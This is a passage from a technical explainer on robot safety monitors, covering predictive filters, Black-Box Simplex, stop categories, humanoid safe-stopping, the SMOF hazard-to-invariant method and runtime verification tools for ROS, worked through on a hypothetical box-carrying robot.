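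Predictive filters search for a plan instead of testing a fixed fallback. For the carrier, the filter might look for twenty commands covering the next two seconds. The first has to be as close as possible to what the policy requested, the path has to stay clear of obstacles, and the last has to leave the base stopped on clear floor. The carrier executes the first command, and the filter plans again. If the search fails, the carrier follows the rest of the last plan the filter found.

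Because the search can include a swerve, this filter may let the policy drive where a braking shield would stop it. To allow for errors, the filter can surround the plan with a tube that contains every path the robot might take. If the base can stray 5 centimetres from its plan, the plan has to keep 5 centimetres further from the racks. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which can take too long for robots with many joints.

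### Black-Box Simplex: an unverified fallback

Classic Simplex requires a fallback controller that has been proven safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes that requirement by verifying individual plans while the robot is moving, instead of the controller that produces them.

In each cycle the main controller proposes a command. The fallback controller, which may be a neural network, adds further commands to form a sequence that should end safely. For the carrier, this might be "keep rolling for a tenth of a second, steer left behind the rack, stop". A decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the robot stays safe throughout and forever afterwards. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one, and the robot carries out the first command.

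If the sequence fails the test or doesn't arrive in time, the decision module continues with the stored sequence from an earlier cycle, which has already passed, so the robot always has a tested plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system remains safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided it starts with one safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the main controller keeps full control as long as its commands are recoverable and both the fallback controller and the decision module work perfectly.

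In a simulated test, twelve robots started on a circle and drove to the opposite side, so that their paths crossed in the middle. The decision module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and the robots never came closer to each other than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

In a second test, simulated F-16s flew towards each other under collision-avoidance networks designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet. When the decision module enforced a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex interfered less with their routes by letting them pass at 1,600 feet. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and their paths began to resemble a roundabout without being programmed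 to do so.

To check seven ground robots, a laptop took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds to calculate every position that sensor errors or disturbances could lead to. Checking the aircraft takes longer. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, one processor handling fifteen aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would probably need faster simulation or several processors.

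This method requires proof that the simulation is adequate, rather than proof that the fallback controller is safe. If the simulated worker keeps walking straight but the real one turns around, a plan that passed the test can still end in a collision. The simulation therefore has to cover everything the worker might do during the plan, and longer plans allow more possibilities.

### A 2026 implementation on a rover

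Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex architecture on a four-wheeled rover that drives through a corridor. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the rover's one computer into two parts and keeps each to its own share of the processors, memory and devices. One part runs the neural network that steers the rover and is connected to the internet. The other runs the monitor, reads the laser scanner and is the only one that can send commands to the motors.

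The monitor defines three zones around the rover. In the outermost zone it limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, in the next to 1 metre per second, and in the innermost it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. When they then commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, the monitor slowed it in time.

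In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two laser scans. They also simulated an attack on the unprotected part by doubling the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor capped its speed near the walls, and the rover finished the 20-metre course without a collision or safety stop.

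Splitting the computer in two added little delay on the rover, where more than 99% of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the two parts within 10 microseconds. The balancing pendulum had a much smaller margin. Its whole loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 runs finished only 24 microseconds before that limit. The tests don't prove a maximum time, so a slower run may still occur, and the monitor checks whether the network's output is fresh in case one does.

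The tests do not show how well the monitor would protect people. The network never exceeds 1 metre per second in normal operation, so the speed caps mattered only when the experimenters raised its output. On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues left out the check of the next state because they lacked computing time. They argue that their safe set was small enough to leave room for error and that the problem the check guards against never occurred in their tests, but they say designers should include it. The scanner data also exclude everything above half a metre, the rover's height. That suits a low rover, but on the box carrier it would leave out a worker's hands on the bench.

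Three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The hypervisor does isolate the two parts from each other, but both run on one chip, so the rover still has only one channel.

### What the guarantees assume

Every proof in this area shows that the robot stays safe if certain conditions hold. Suppose the carrier's monitor intervenes at the last moment, when it calculates that the worker is 0.71 metres away, and one of these conditions does not hold.

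| Condition that fails | Example | Speed when the carrier hits the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | Braking at 2 m/s² after 0.1 s | It stops just in time |
| The state estimate is correct | The worker is 10 cm closer than measured | 0.63 m/s |
| The model's error is within its bound | The floor slopes down by 3 degrees | 0.76 m/s |
| The actuators have enough force | Worn brakes deliver half the assumed force | 1.06 m/s |
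| The monitor and brakes act on time | The delay is 0.3 s | 1.10 m/s |
| Nothing can bypass the monitor | The brake command never reaches the wheels | 1.50 m/s |

Designers can allow for a wrong state estimate by subtracting the largest likely error from every measured distance. This does not help if the scanner misses the worker altogether. Nesti and colleagues do not deal with sensor faults and recommend a separate module to detect them. The F-16 system checks for such faults, because a monitor acting on a false attitude reading might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

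A bound on model error works the same way. If the designers know that slopes and wet patches can reduce braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, they can calculate the safe set with that figure and accept that the robot will brake earlier. The bound is hard to know, however. Nesti and colleagues varied the numbers in their pendulum model by 5% and found no state that the monitor wrongly classed as safe, but they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

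A filter can fail even when the brakes work properly, because they may not be strong enough. If a worker steps out 0.4 metres ahead of the carrier, the carrier is immediately outside the safe set. With γ = 4, the barrier formula then requires braking at 2.9 metres per second squared, which is harder than the carrier can brake. Two rules can also conflict. If a fuller box of bolts spills when the carrier brakes harder than 1.2 metres per second squared, and the collision rule requires 1.4, no command satisfies both. The designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and here the carrier should avoid the collision and let the bolts spill. Such conflicts become more common as the hazard analysis adds rules to the monitor.

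Late execution is dangerous because most tests miss it. An ordinary operating system may run the monitor on time for weeks and then delay it by a fifth of a second while running something else. A real-time operating system limits such delays. The monitor should also treat a missing command as unsafe, as the decision module in Black-Box Simplex does when a plan arrives too late.

Preventing the controller from bypassing the monitor starts with the wiring. On Nesti's rover, the network can reach the motors only through the monitor. If the box carrier's policy could write to the motor drives directly, or if a maintenance program left such a path open, the robot could hit the worker even though the proof was correct.

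People can bypass a monitor as well, and they are more likely to do so if it often intervenes for no reason. The developers of the F-16 system ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". They had test pilots fly towards the ground at various angles to find out how late an alert pilot would pull up, and set the system to act later than that. One pilot told researchers that a single false manoeuvre would probably make pilots switch the system off.

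## What if stopping the robot is itself dangerous?

Almost every safeguard described so far ends by stopping the robot, and the fallback controller in a Simplex architecture often only brakes. Stopping is usually right for the box carrier in an aisle, but it can be wrong when a robot is pressing on somebody or holding a load above head height. A two-legged robot falls over if it is stopped by cutting the power.

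### Three kinds of stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the motors' power. They are unrelated to the circuit categories B to 4.

| Stop category | Motor power | What the arm does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | A fault in the safety system, or an exceeded safety limit |
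| 1 | Cut once the robot has stopped | Slows down along its path | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Stays on | Slows down and holds its position | Protective stop |

These uses come from the *Safety FAQ* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms. ABB, however, sets category 0 as the default for the emergency stop on its IRB 2600 arm, so pressing it can have different effects on two arms in the same factory.

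A Category 0 stop needs only the brakes, so it suits a robot whose drives or electronics may be faulty, but the arm can swing into something its program would have avoided. *Stop Category*, from the Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics, adds that such stops can wear out the joint brakes and advises against them unless they are unavoidable. On the box carrier, locking the wheels at 1.5 metres per second could also throw bolts across the aisle.

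Category 1 avoids this but depends on working drives. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the robot has stopped. Category 2 lets the carrier set off again as soon as a worker has passed. The standards do not accept Category 2 for an emergency stop, because motors that still have power can move the robot if its control software malfunctions.

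### A person trapped by a stopped robot

Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *Safety of interactive robotics*, identified 25 severe robot accidents in Finnish databases. In most of them, the robot crushed a person against a rigid object. Masson cites this analysis to argue that shutting a robot down may be the wrong response, since the person stays stuck and the injury gets worse. Twenty-five cases from one country are too few to support Masson's application of the finding to accidents between people and robots in general, but the argument about clamping holds even if such accidents are rare.

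Suppose the box carrier's arm traps a hand against a workbench and travels another 3 millimetres before it stops. Test devices use a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand, so the arm would press with 225 newtons. That is acceptable for the first half second. After that, a clamping limit of 140 newtons applies, but the brakes still hold the arm in place. The arm would have to back off by just over 1 millimetre to meet the limit, and by 3 to free the hand.

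Malm and colleagues noted that practice at the time typically ruled out active movement after a collision unless a person supervised it. They argued that moving the robot away and releasing the pressure could save lives, but that this would require changing the safety requirements or interpreting them differently. The caution is understandable, because a robot that moves by itself after an accident could strike a rescuer or pull on a hand caught in the gripper.

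The alternative is to release the arm by hand. ABB's emergency stop cuts all power except to the circuits for releasing the brakes manually. Someone has to be there to release them, and if the joint carries the arm's weight, releasing its brake lets the arm sag, possibly onto the trapped hand.

For the box carrier, an automatic release of a few millimetres seems the better choice. The arm would reverse along the path it had just travelled, which was clear a moment earlier, and then hold still. A false alarm would have almost no consequences. The case is harder if the base has pinned a worker's leg against a rack, because the carrier must reverse further and, like the robot Alfred, could back into somebody behind it.

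### A load in the air

The US workplace safety agency OSHA warns that a robot arm can fall on a worker if a hydraulic line leaks or ruptures and loses pressure. Electric arms usually have brakes that close when the power fails, but the gripper needs its own protection. If a suction gripper's pump stops, a box held 1.5 metres up falls and hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second. The designer can power the pump from a supply that stays on when the robot is stopped, or choose a gripper held closed by springs.

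Holding the box up is only a temporary solution, since somebody may walk underneath it. Lowering it requires powered joints, and a category 0 stop cuts power to them.

The right response can also change from one second to the next. If the carrier stops while putting a box on a bench, the box may be half over the edge with the gripper already open. At that point the arm should finish the movement, whereas a few centimetres earlier it should pull back. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends approving such responses in advance, then interrupting the robot at random points and comparing what it does with the approved plan. The article concerns robots that lose their authorization to act, but the test would work equally well for safety stops.

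### Why a humanoid cannot just switch off

In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They warn that designers must assume a humanoid's pose is unstable even when every joint is braked.

A humanoid with locked joints falls roughly like a pole of length L, whose top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot of average height, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds.

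*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats an emergency stop as a manoeuvre, in which a fallback controller keeps the robot balanced, manages its contact with the ground and brings it to a stable posture called the minimum risk condition. The manoeuvre works only from certain states, which the paper calls the safe-stoppable envelope. The envelope is a safe set for one particular fallback controller, and a neural network learns to recognize it.

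Outside the envelope, such as in the middle of a fast run, trying to stay upright may be worse than falling in a controlled way. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents a rule for choosing between the two when the stop command arrives. In simulation, a Unitree G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from the other 6,500 or so. The states came from motion-capture recordings unlike its training data. The rule also rated 3.89% of the unstoppable states as stoppable.

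Those starts were probably harder than ordinary factory work. Still, a humanoid that received one stop command a day and failed 3.6% of them would fail about once a month. Performance level (PL) d allows at most one dangerous failure in 114 years.

Prather and Keller outline a scale of responses to a fault, an emergency stop or a loss of power. The last column adds what each response depends on.

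| Level | Response | What must work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power cut to everything | Nothing |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the motion | Brakes |
| 2 | The robot curls up, wherever people are | Joint motors and their power supply |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state | Also sensors and planning |
| 3-1 | The same, even after the main power fails | Also a reserve supply |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a collapse would miss people | Nothing after the failure, but sensors and planning at all times before it |

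Level 4 is attractive because the robot needs no working parts after the failure. But if there are workers on both sides, it may have no safe direction to fall.

### What has to be trusted

On a humanoid, the fallback controller has to balance as well as brake, so the trusted part of the system grows to include the inertial sensor, the balance software, the battery and every motor in the legs.

Suppose a humanoid uses the scanner, processor and contactor from the earlier example, which together fail dangerously about once in 29 years. To sit down it also needs an inertial sensor, a battery and twelve leg motors. If each of these fourteen parts fails once in 100 years, and any one failure makes the robot fall, the mean time to dangerous failure is

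1 / (1/50 + 1/100 + 1/200 + 14/100) ≈ 5.7 years

ISO 13849-1 classes that as low.

Redundancy must therefore let the robot keep balancing with one part broken. That could mean two sets of windings in each motor, two batteries, and three inertial sensors so that a voter can identify a faulty one. The remaining parts have to work only until the robot is sitting. If sitting down takes three seconds, the chance of an independent second failure in that time is about 1 in 60 million at the rate above.

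The remaining danger comes mostly from causes that hardware redundancy does not address. Two copies of a balance program contain the same mistakes, and both can work correctly while the robot slips on a wet floor. Prather and Keller argue that performance levels, which are based on failures per hour, suit such hazards badly. Whether the robot keeps its balance depends on the push, the floor and its posture, and it may fall with no part broken. They point to ISO 21448, a car industry standard that covers functions that fall short without malfunctioning. When they wrote, no standard test existed for balance control as a safety function.

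Preparing the manoeuvres in advance can shrink the trusted part. Masson describes a helicopter project that computed a library of emergency trajectories before flight. The component that executes a trajectory needs certification, but the planner does not. A humanoid could store a few ways of kneeling or sitting, though it would still have to balance while carrying them out.

Masson also describes a soft stop run by the main controller, with a reliable hard stop as backup. The box carrier could use a soft stop to back away from a trapped hand and brake if that failed, but a humanoid's last resort is to fall.

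### What makers and users do in 2026

Most dependable protection still comes from keeping people away from the robots. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, relies mainly on a light curtain and the layout of the workspace. If someone crosses the curtain, the robot must stop and stay balanced on its feet, and it may not move again until an operator resets it. The robot's own laser scanner can also stop it, but the study leaves the scanner out of the certified argument because its performance level and independence are not established. Staying upright after the stop depends on the balance controller.

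For a robot working without a fence, Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended according to its speed. When somebody approaches, the robot would plant both feet and stand almost motionless. If this takes a second and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a 1.63-metre robot has to react when the person is about 3.2 metres away. Few factory aisles are wide enough for someone to pass the robot without making it stop. They also mention soft surfaces, air bags and overhead gantries that could catch a falling robot.

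Some makers say they have made the fall itself less dangerous. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Journal that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and that if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A convincing test of his claim would have to show where the robot lands when it is walking, carrying a load or losing all power.

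Others use wheels instead of legs, but a wheeled robot can still tip over if it brakes too hard. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin said, "It will not fall." The low centre of mass helps, but a wheeled robot starts to tip when it brakes harder than g × b/h, where b is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of its centre of mass. If b is 0.3 metres and a heavy load raises h to 1 metre, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared, which an emergency stop could exceed.

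Brandt argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a fall by a robot weighing more than 30 kilograms is a physical hazard, and that some settings may demand PL e. Brandt has a competitor's interest in this debate as chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms but not legged robots, but the point about weight is sound.

### The standard for balancing robots

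ISO lists its planned standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. In June 2025 it was a working draft, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue page from the Serbian standards body ISS. The next step is normally a public draft on which national standards bodies vote. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, aiming to publish around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it.

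The draft covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid steered entirely by remote control would therefore fall outside the standard, although it can topple onto a worker just as easily. A second part will cover complete applications.

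The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The EU's new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will have to comply with it for more than a year without this standard. Prather and Keller reviewed existing safety standards and found only one that did not exclude legged machines, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It requires stable travel, but the only cause of tipping it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

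## How are a monitor's rules derived from a hazard analysis?

A monitor's rules set which condition triggers which response, such as braking the robot, backing it away from a trapped hand or making it kneel. The box carrier's base, arm and gripper can each cause harm, and some dangers arise only when two of them act together. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, notes that designers typically choose these rules ad hoc. The laboratory's alternative, SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework), derives the rules from a hazard analysis and checks them by computer. Researchers there have applied it to a KUKA manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. Masson, whose thesis extends the method, describes the first two in detail.

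### Looking for hazards with guide words

The analysis, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), begins with diagrams of the robot's tasks, which show each message between the robot and its operator and each condition that has to hold. Analysts combine each message and condition with guide words such as "no", "other than" and "later", and work out what would happen if it deviated that way. In the examples below, the airport rows come from Masson's thesis and the KUKA rows from *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (2016), a set of slides by Masson, Machin and colleagues.

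| Robot | Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Operator loads a map | Other than | It is the wrong map | Robot drives through a prohibited zone |
| Airport | Robot follows a line of runway lights | No | It leaves the line | Robot hits a light |
| KUKA | Robot presents its gripper to a person | Later | The person has stopped paying attention | Gripper hits the person |
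| KUKA | Robot calculates a path for its arm | No | The path ignores the need to keep the box level | Parts fall on somebody |

Many deviations are harmless. If the KUKA robot calculates no path, it interrupts its task and nobody is in danger. For the airport robot, the analysts examined 1,623 combinations and could make sense of 226. Of these, 97 could do damage, and they reduced to ten hazards.

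The monitor is responsible for only four of the ten. Operating rules deal with five, for example by having the control tower confirm which runway the robot may enter, and the robot's mechanical design deals with one.

Masson describes such analyses as systematic but not exhaustive. They start from the task as the designers planned it, so analysts could easily miss a worker who climbs onto the box carrier to reach a high shelf. The analyses are also slow, and some developers now have AI do them. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model fills in a hazard table for each command.

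### Turning a hazard into a condition the monitor can check

Engineers rewrite each hazard as a safety invariant, a condition on quantities that the monitor can measure. For example, a monitor that cannot detect parts falling on somebody can instead check that a gripped box does not tilt beyond a set angle.

Turning a hazard into an invariant relies on expertise, and Masson acknowledges that no method exists for it. One hazard for the airport robot was that nobody could clear it from the runway for an emergency landing. The first idea was for the robot to drive itself off, but engineers would then have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. They decided instead that the operator must always be able to find the robot and fetch it. Since the robot reports its position by radio, the invariant was that it must not move while communication is down.

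LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* gives a looser version, which only forbids the robot from travelling a long distance without communication. Both versions address the hazard, but they would stop the robot at different times, and the hazard analysis alone does not determine which is right.

The analysis of the KUKA robot produced 13 invariants, of which the monitor could enforce seven. To enforce an invariant, a monitor needs a sensor that detects the danger in advance and some means of preventing it. Where either is missing, designers need another form of protection.

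### Warning states and interventions

One of the seven invariants is that the arm must not be extended when the base moves above a maximum speed. Suppose this limit is 0.5 metres per second on the box carrier, the base can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the brakes take a tenth of a second to act. The speed can rise by 0.1 metres per second in that time, so the monitor must act once the speed reaches 0.4 metres per second.

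SMOF uses speed ranges rather than exact speeds. Three ranges (below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 or more) and two arm positions (folded and extended) make six states. A speed of 0.5 or more with the arm extended is the catastrophic state. The three states from which the robot could reach it in one step are warning states, and the other two are safe.

The engineers then list the interventions available to the monitor, with the effect of each and the conditions under which it works. Braking keeps the speed from rising into the next range, but only if it starts as soon as the speed enters the middle range, because later the speed may already be just below the limit. An arm lock prevents the arm from extending, but only if the arm is still folded.

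A rule assigns interventions to a warning state, and a complete set of rules for one invariant is a strategy.

### Two requirements for a strategy

SMOF states its requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for the possible futures of a system. The safety requirement is

AG(¬cata)

Here A means "in all possible futures", G means "at every moment", and ¬cata means that the robot is not in a catastrophic state. A monitor that never releases the brakes satisfies this formula, so SMOF adds a second requirement, permissiveness. For every state s that is not catastrophic,

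AG(EF(s))

E means "in at least one possible future" and F means "at some moment". Wherever the robot ends up, it must still have some way of reaching s.

SMOF then searches for a strategy that satisfies both. With brakes alone, the monitor has two options in each of the three warning states, which gives 2³ = 8 candidate strategies. With brakes and an arm lock, it has four options in each state, which gives 4³ = 64. SMOF arranges the candidates in a tree and tests them with the model checker NuSMV, abandoning any branch that cannot lead to a solution.

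### The arm and the speed limit

With brakes alone, the search finds no strategy that meets both requirements. If the carrier exceeds 0.5 metres per second with its arm folded, the arm could extend before the brakes have slowed the base. A safe strategy therefore has to brake in the middle range whatever the arm is doing, so the carrier can never drive fast. It would take a minute to drive down a 30-metre aisle, instead of 20 seconds at 1.5 metres per second.

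Adding the arm lock gives exactly one strategy that is both safe and permissive.

| Speed | Arm | Type of state | Brakes only | Brakes and arm lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 m/s | Folded | Safe | No action | No action |
| Below 0.4 m/s | Extended | Safe | No action | No action |
| 0.4 to 0.5 m/s | Folded | Warning | Brake | Lock arm |
| 0.4 to 0.5 m/s | Extended | Warning | Brake | Brake |
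| 0.5 m/s or more | Folded | Warning | Never reached | Lock arm |
| 0.5 m/s or more | Extended | Catastrophic | Never reached | Never reached |

The carrier can now drive fast after folding its arm, and extend the arm after slowing below 0.4 metres per second.

Masson points out that adding an intervention, such as the arm lock, may require an extra actuator or new software. The intervention must also be as trustworthy as the brakes, and the proof assumes that it is. In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, Machin et al. assume that the monitor has no faults and that its sensors are perfect, and they rely on redundancy and verification to make this true.

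### When no strategy passes

The box-tilting invariant was harder. At first the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating, and no safe strategy existed because the robot could grip a box with its gripper already tilted too far.

One solution was to weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area. The industrial partner had said that parts spilled inside the area would fall from a low height and do little harm. The other was to build a new intervention, a lock that keeps the gripper from closing. With the lock added, SMOF found a strategy that satisfies the original invariant by stopping the rotation when the robot holds a box and locking the gripper when it is tilted and empty. The lock seems the better solution for the box carrier because the robot works among people everywhere it goes.

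Masson also designed a procedure that proposes new interventions automatically. For the tilting problem, it led to the strategy with the gripper lock and to another that opened the gripper whenever a held box came close to the maximum angle. The second strategy satisfies the invariant because a dropped box is no longer a gripped box. To rule it out, an engineer has to notice the problem or have written another invariant against dropping boxes.

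Sometimes the available interventions cannot satisfy the second requirement, permissiveness. The airport robot must not enter prohibited zones, and the only intervention available was a full stop. After a full stop, the robot stays beside the zone and cannot return to states further away, which violates permissiveness. Masson replaced this requirement with the weaker EF(s), which only requires that the robot can reach each state from its starting point. In practice, a person then has to move the stopped robot.

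According to LAAS-CNRS, the default version of permissiveness is very demanding and is often why the search fails. Engineers can instead describe the robot's tasks and require only the states those tasks need. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* reports that this allows the tool to find more strategies. For example, if the box carrier never had to exceed 0.5 metres per second, brakes alone would be enough.

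### From 16 warning states to 94

The airport robot's hardest invariant was that it must not collide with an obstacle. The robot measures the brightness of runway lights with a sensor that sticks out from its side and passes 15 to 20 centimetres above them, so it has to drive very close to low obstacles while still keeping away from people.

The original laser scanners, mounted low on the robot, could not distinguish a light from a leg. A third scanner, higher up on the arm that holds the light sensor, solved this. If a low scanner detects something and the high one doesn't, the obstacle is low enough to pass underneath. Stopping could not be the only intervention, because the robot would have stopped at every light. After several rounds of discussion with the manufacturer's engineers, Masson added a second intervention, which prevents the robot from steering towards the lights.

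Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point, ignoring its width. This gave 16 warning states, and SMOF found a strategy that stops the robot when a high obstacle is nearby and restricts steering when a low obstacle is close to the light sensor.

Real obstacles have width, and several can be present at once. A second model therefore divided the surroundings into five zones, any number of which could be occupied, and the number of warning states rose to 94. With two interventions, each warning state has up to four options, so the number of candidate strategies rose from at most 4¹⁶, about 4 billion, to at most 4⁹⁴, about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The thorough version of the search could not finish in a realistic time. A faster version, which may skip valid strategies, finished in four minutes and found no valid strategy.

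Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, using the solution to the simpler model as a guide, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive. Checking one strategy is far easier than searching through all of them, so the method still helped after the automatic search had failed, although the engineer had to know roughly what the answer was.

The proof covers the zones, whose sizes depend on separate assumptions. The engineers assumed that no vehicle would be on the runway and that pedestrians move at about 5 kilometres an hour, slower than the walking speed in ISO/TS 15066.

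### Checking that rules do not conflict

SMOF finds a strategy for each invariant separately, which keeps the models small but means the strategies can conflict. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car with one rule to brake when the car in front is too close and another to speed up when the car behind is too close.

To find clashes, engineers combine the models. On the airport robot, the speed invariant used three speed ranges and the collision invariant only distinguished between standing and moving, so the combined model has four: standing, moving slowly, near the limit and over it. The engineers then list the pairs of interventions that must never happen together. For each pair i and j, NuSMV checks

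AG(¬(i ∧ j))

which means that in no possible future does the monitor apply both at once. It also checks permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant may cut off states that another strategy had left open. The four airport strategies passed.

The model checker detects crude contradictions by itself, such as increasing and decreasing the same variable, but it depends on the engineers' list for subtler ones. For example, the overfull box of bolts spills under the braking needed to avoid a collision. If the model had a single intervention called "brake", gentle and hard braking would be the same command, and the checker would find no conflict.

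### Monitors generated from temporal logic

Runtime verification begins one step later than SMOF, with a requirement already written as a formula. Software then generates a monitor from the formula. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) places runtime verification between testing, which takes little effort but guarantees nothing, and formal verification, which gives strong guarantees but scales badly. The monitor checks only the current run, so it does not need a model of everything the robot might do.

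The formulas usually belong to linear temporal logic, which describes a single run. For example,

G(open_gripper_request → ¬driving)

means that at every moment, if a request to open the gripper arrives, the robot is not driving. The generated monitor has to remember only whether the base is driving, and looks this up whenever a request arrives. Permissiveness has no counterpart here, because the formula AG(EF(s)) is about futures that the robot could reach but may never enter, and a monitor cannot observe those.

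Runtime verification and SMOF also intervene differently. Masson explains that a runtime verification monitor can block, delay or insert events in a sequence. A SMOF monitor instead keeps measured physical values within limits. A monitor can delay a command to open the gripper, but it cannot control when a worker steps into the aisle.

Even a simple requirement can change on its way into a formula. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Their requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They entered it in FRET, a tool that translates structured English into logic, and obtained

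G(too_close → F stopped)

The formula uses F ("eventually") instead of a time limit because the model checker could not handle explicit times. A robot that hits the obstacle and stops a minute later satisfies this formula. A runtime monitor could never report a violation, because the robot might still stop.

The proof also covers only what the monitoring program records. The program records that the robot has stopped right after sending the stop command, so the proof would hold even if the brakes were broken. In laboratory tests with barrels and cones, which the researchers sometimes moved into the robot's way, the robot did stop every time. However, with a tenth of a second of delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the box carrier could stop within five centimetres only from speeds below about 0.3 metres per second.

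### Current tools for robot middleware

Benjumea and colleagues built their monitor on the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is middleware, software that carries messages between a robot's programs. Because most messages pass through ROS, a monitor can intercept them without any change to the programs. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) gives an overview of the tools that do this.

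| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| ROSRV | Intercepts commands and messages and checks them with generated monitors |
| ROSMonitoring | Sends intercepted messages to a separate checker, which can use any specification language |
| FRET, Ogma and Copilot | Together turn structured requirements into monitors for ROS 2 |
| TeSSLa-ROS-Bridge | Connects ROS to monitors written in the language TeSSLa |
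| RTAMT | Calculates by how much a signal satisfies or breaks a formula |
| RTLola adapter | Connects monitors written in the language RTLola to ROS messages and service calls |

ROS 2 runs longer jobs, such as driving to a workbench, as "actions". One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, it reports progress and then a result. A monitor that checks each message separately cannot tell whether the robot is still driving. Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended ROSMonitoring to follow each goal from acceptance to completion.

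They tested it with three rules in simulation, on a wheeled base with an arm, much like the box carrier. The monitor lets the robot start driving only if its arm is folded or in a compact carrying pose. While the robot is driving, the monitor rejects new arm movements and new requests to open the gripper. In one scenario the robot picked up a box, set off on a five-metre drive and received a command to open the gripper after two metres. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and drove on to its destination.

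Each check adds delay because the monitor waits for an answer on every message. In a benchmark of short calculations, the checks added a median of 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, depending on how much data the action produced. At 1.5 metres per second, the carrier travels about 2.5 centimetres in 17 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the monitor is only deciding whether a drive may begin. But all checks share one connection, and the benchmark ran one action at a time, so it does not show how long checks take when many actions run at once.

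The three rules also leave a gap. If the arm has just accepted a command to unfold but has barely moved, its joints still match the folded pose, so the first rule allows a request to drive. The other two rules reject only new requests, so the arm keeps unfolding while the base drives. A fourth rule, against starting to drive while an arm movement is in progress, would close the gap. A model checker with a model of the arm could have found this sequence before the robot moved, whereas a runtime monitor checks only the rules people thought to write.

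## Can safety be reduced to a few explicit rules?

Anyone can read a short list of rules and check whether a robot follows them. Such lists have worked well for decades for robots behind fences. The most important rule in a fenced cell is "no motion while the gate is open". A switch on the gate feeds a stop circuit like the emergency stop button's, so opening the gate stops the arm whatever its program is doing.

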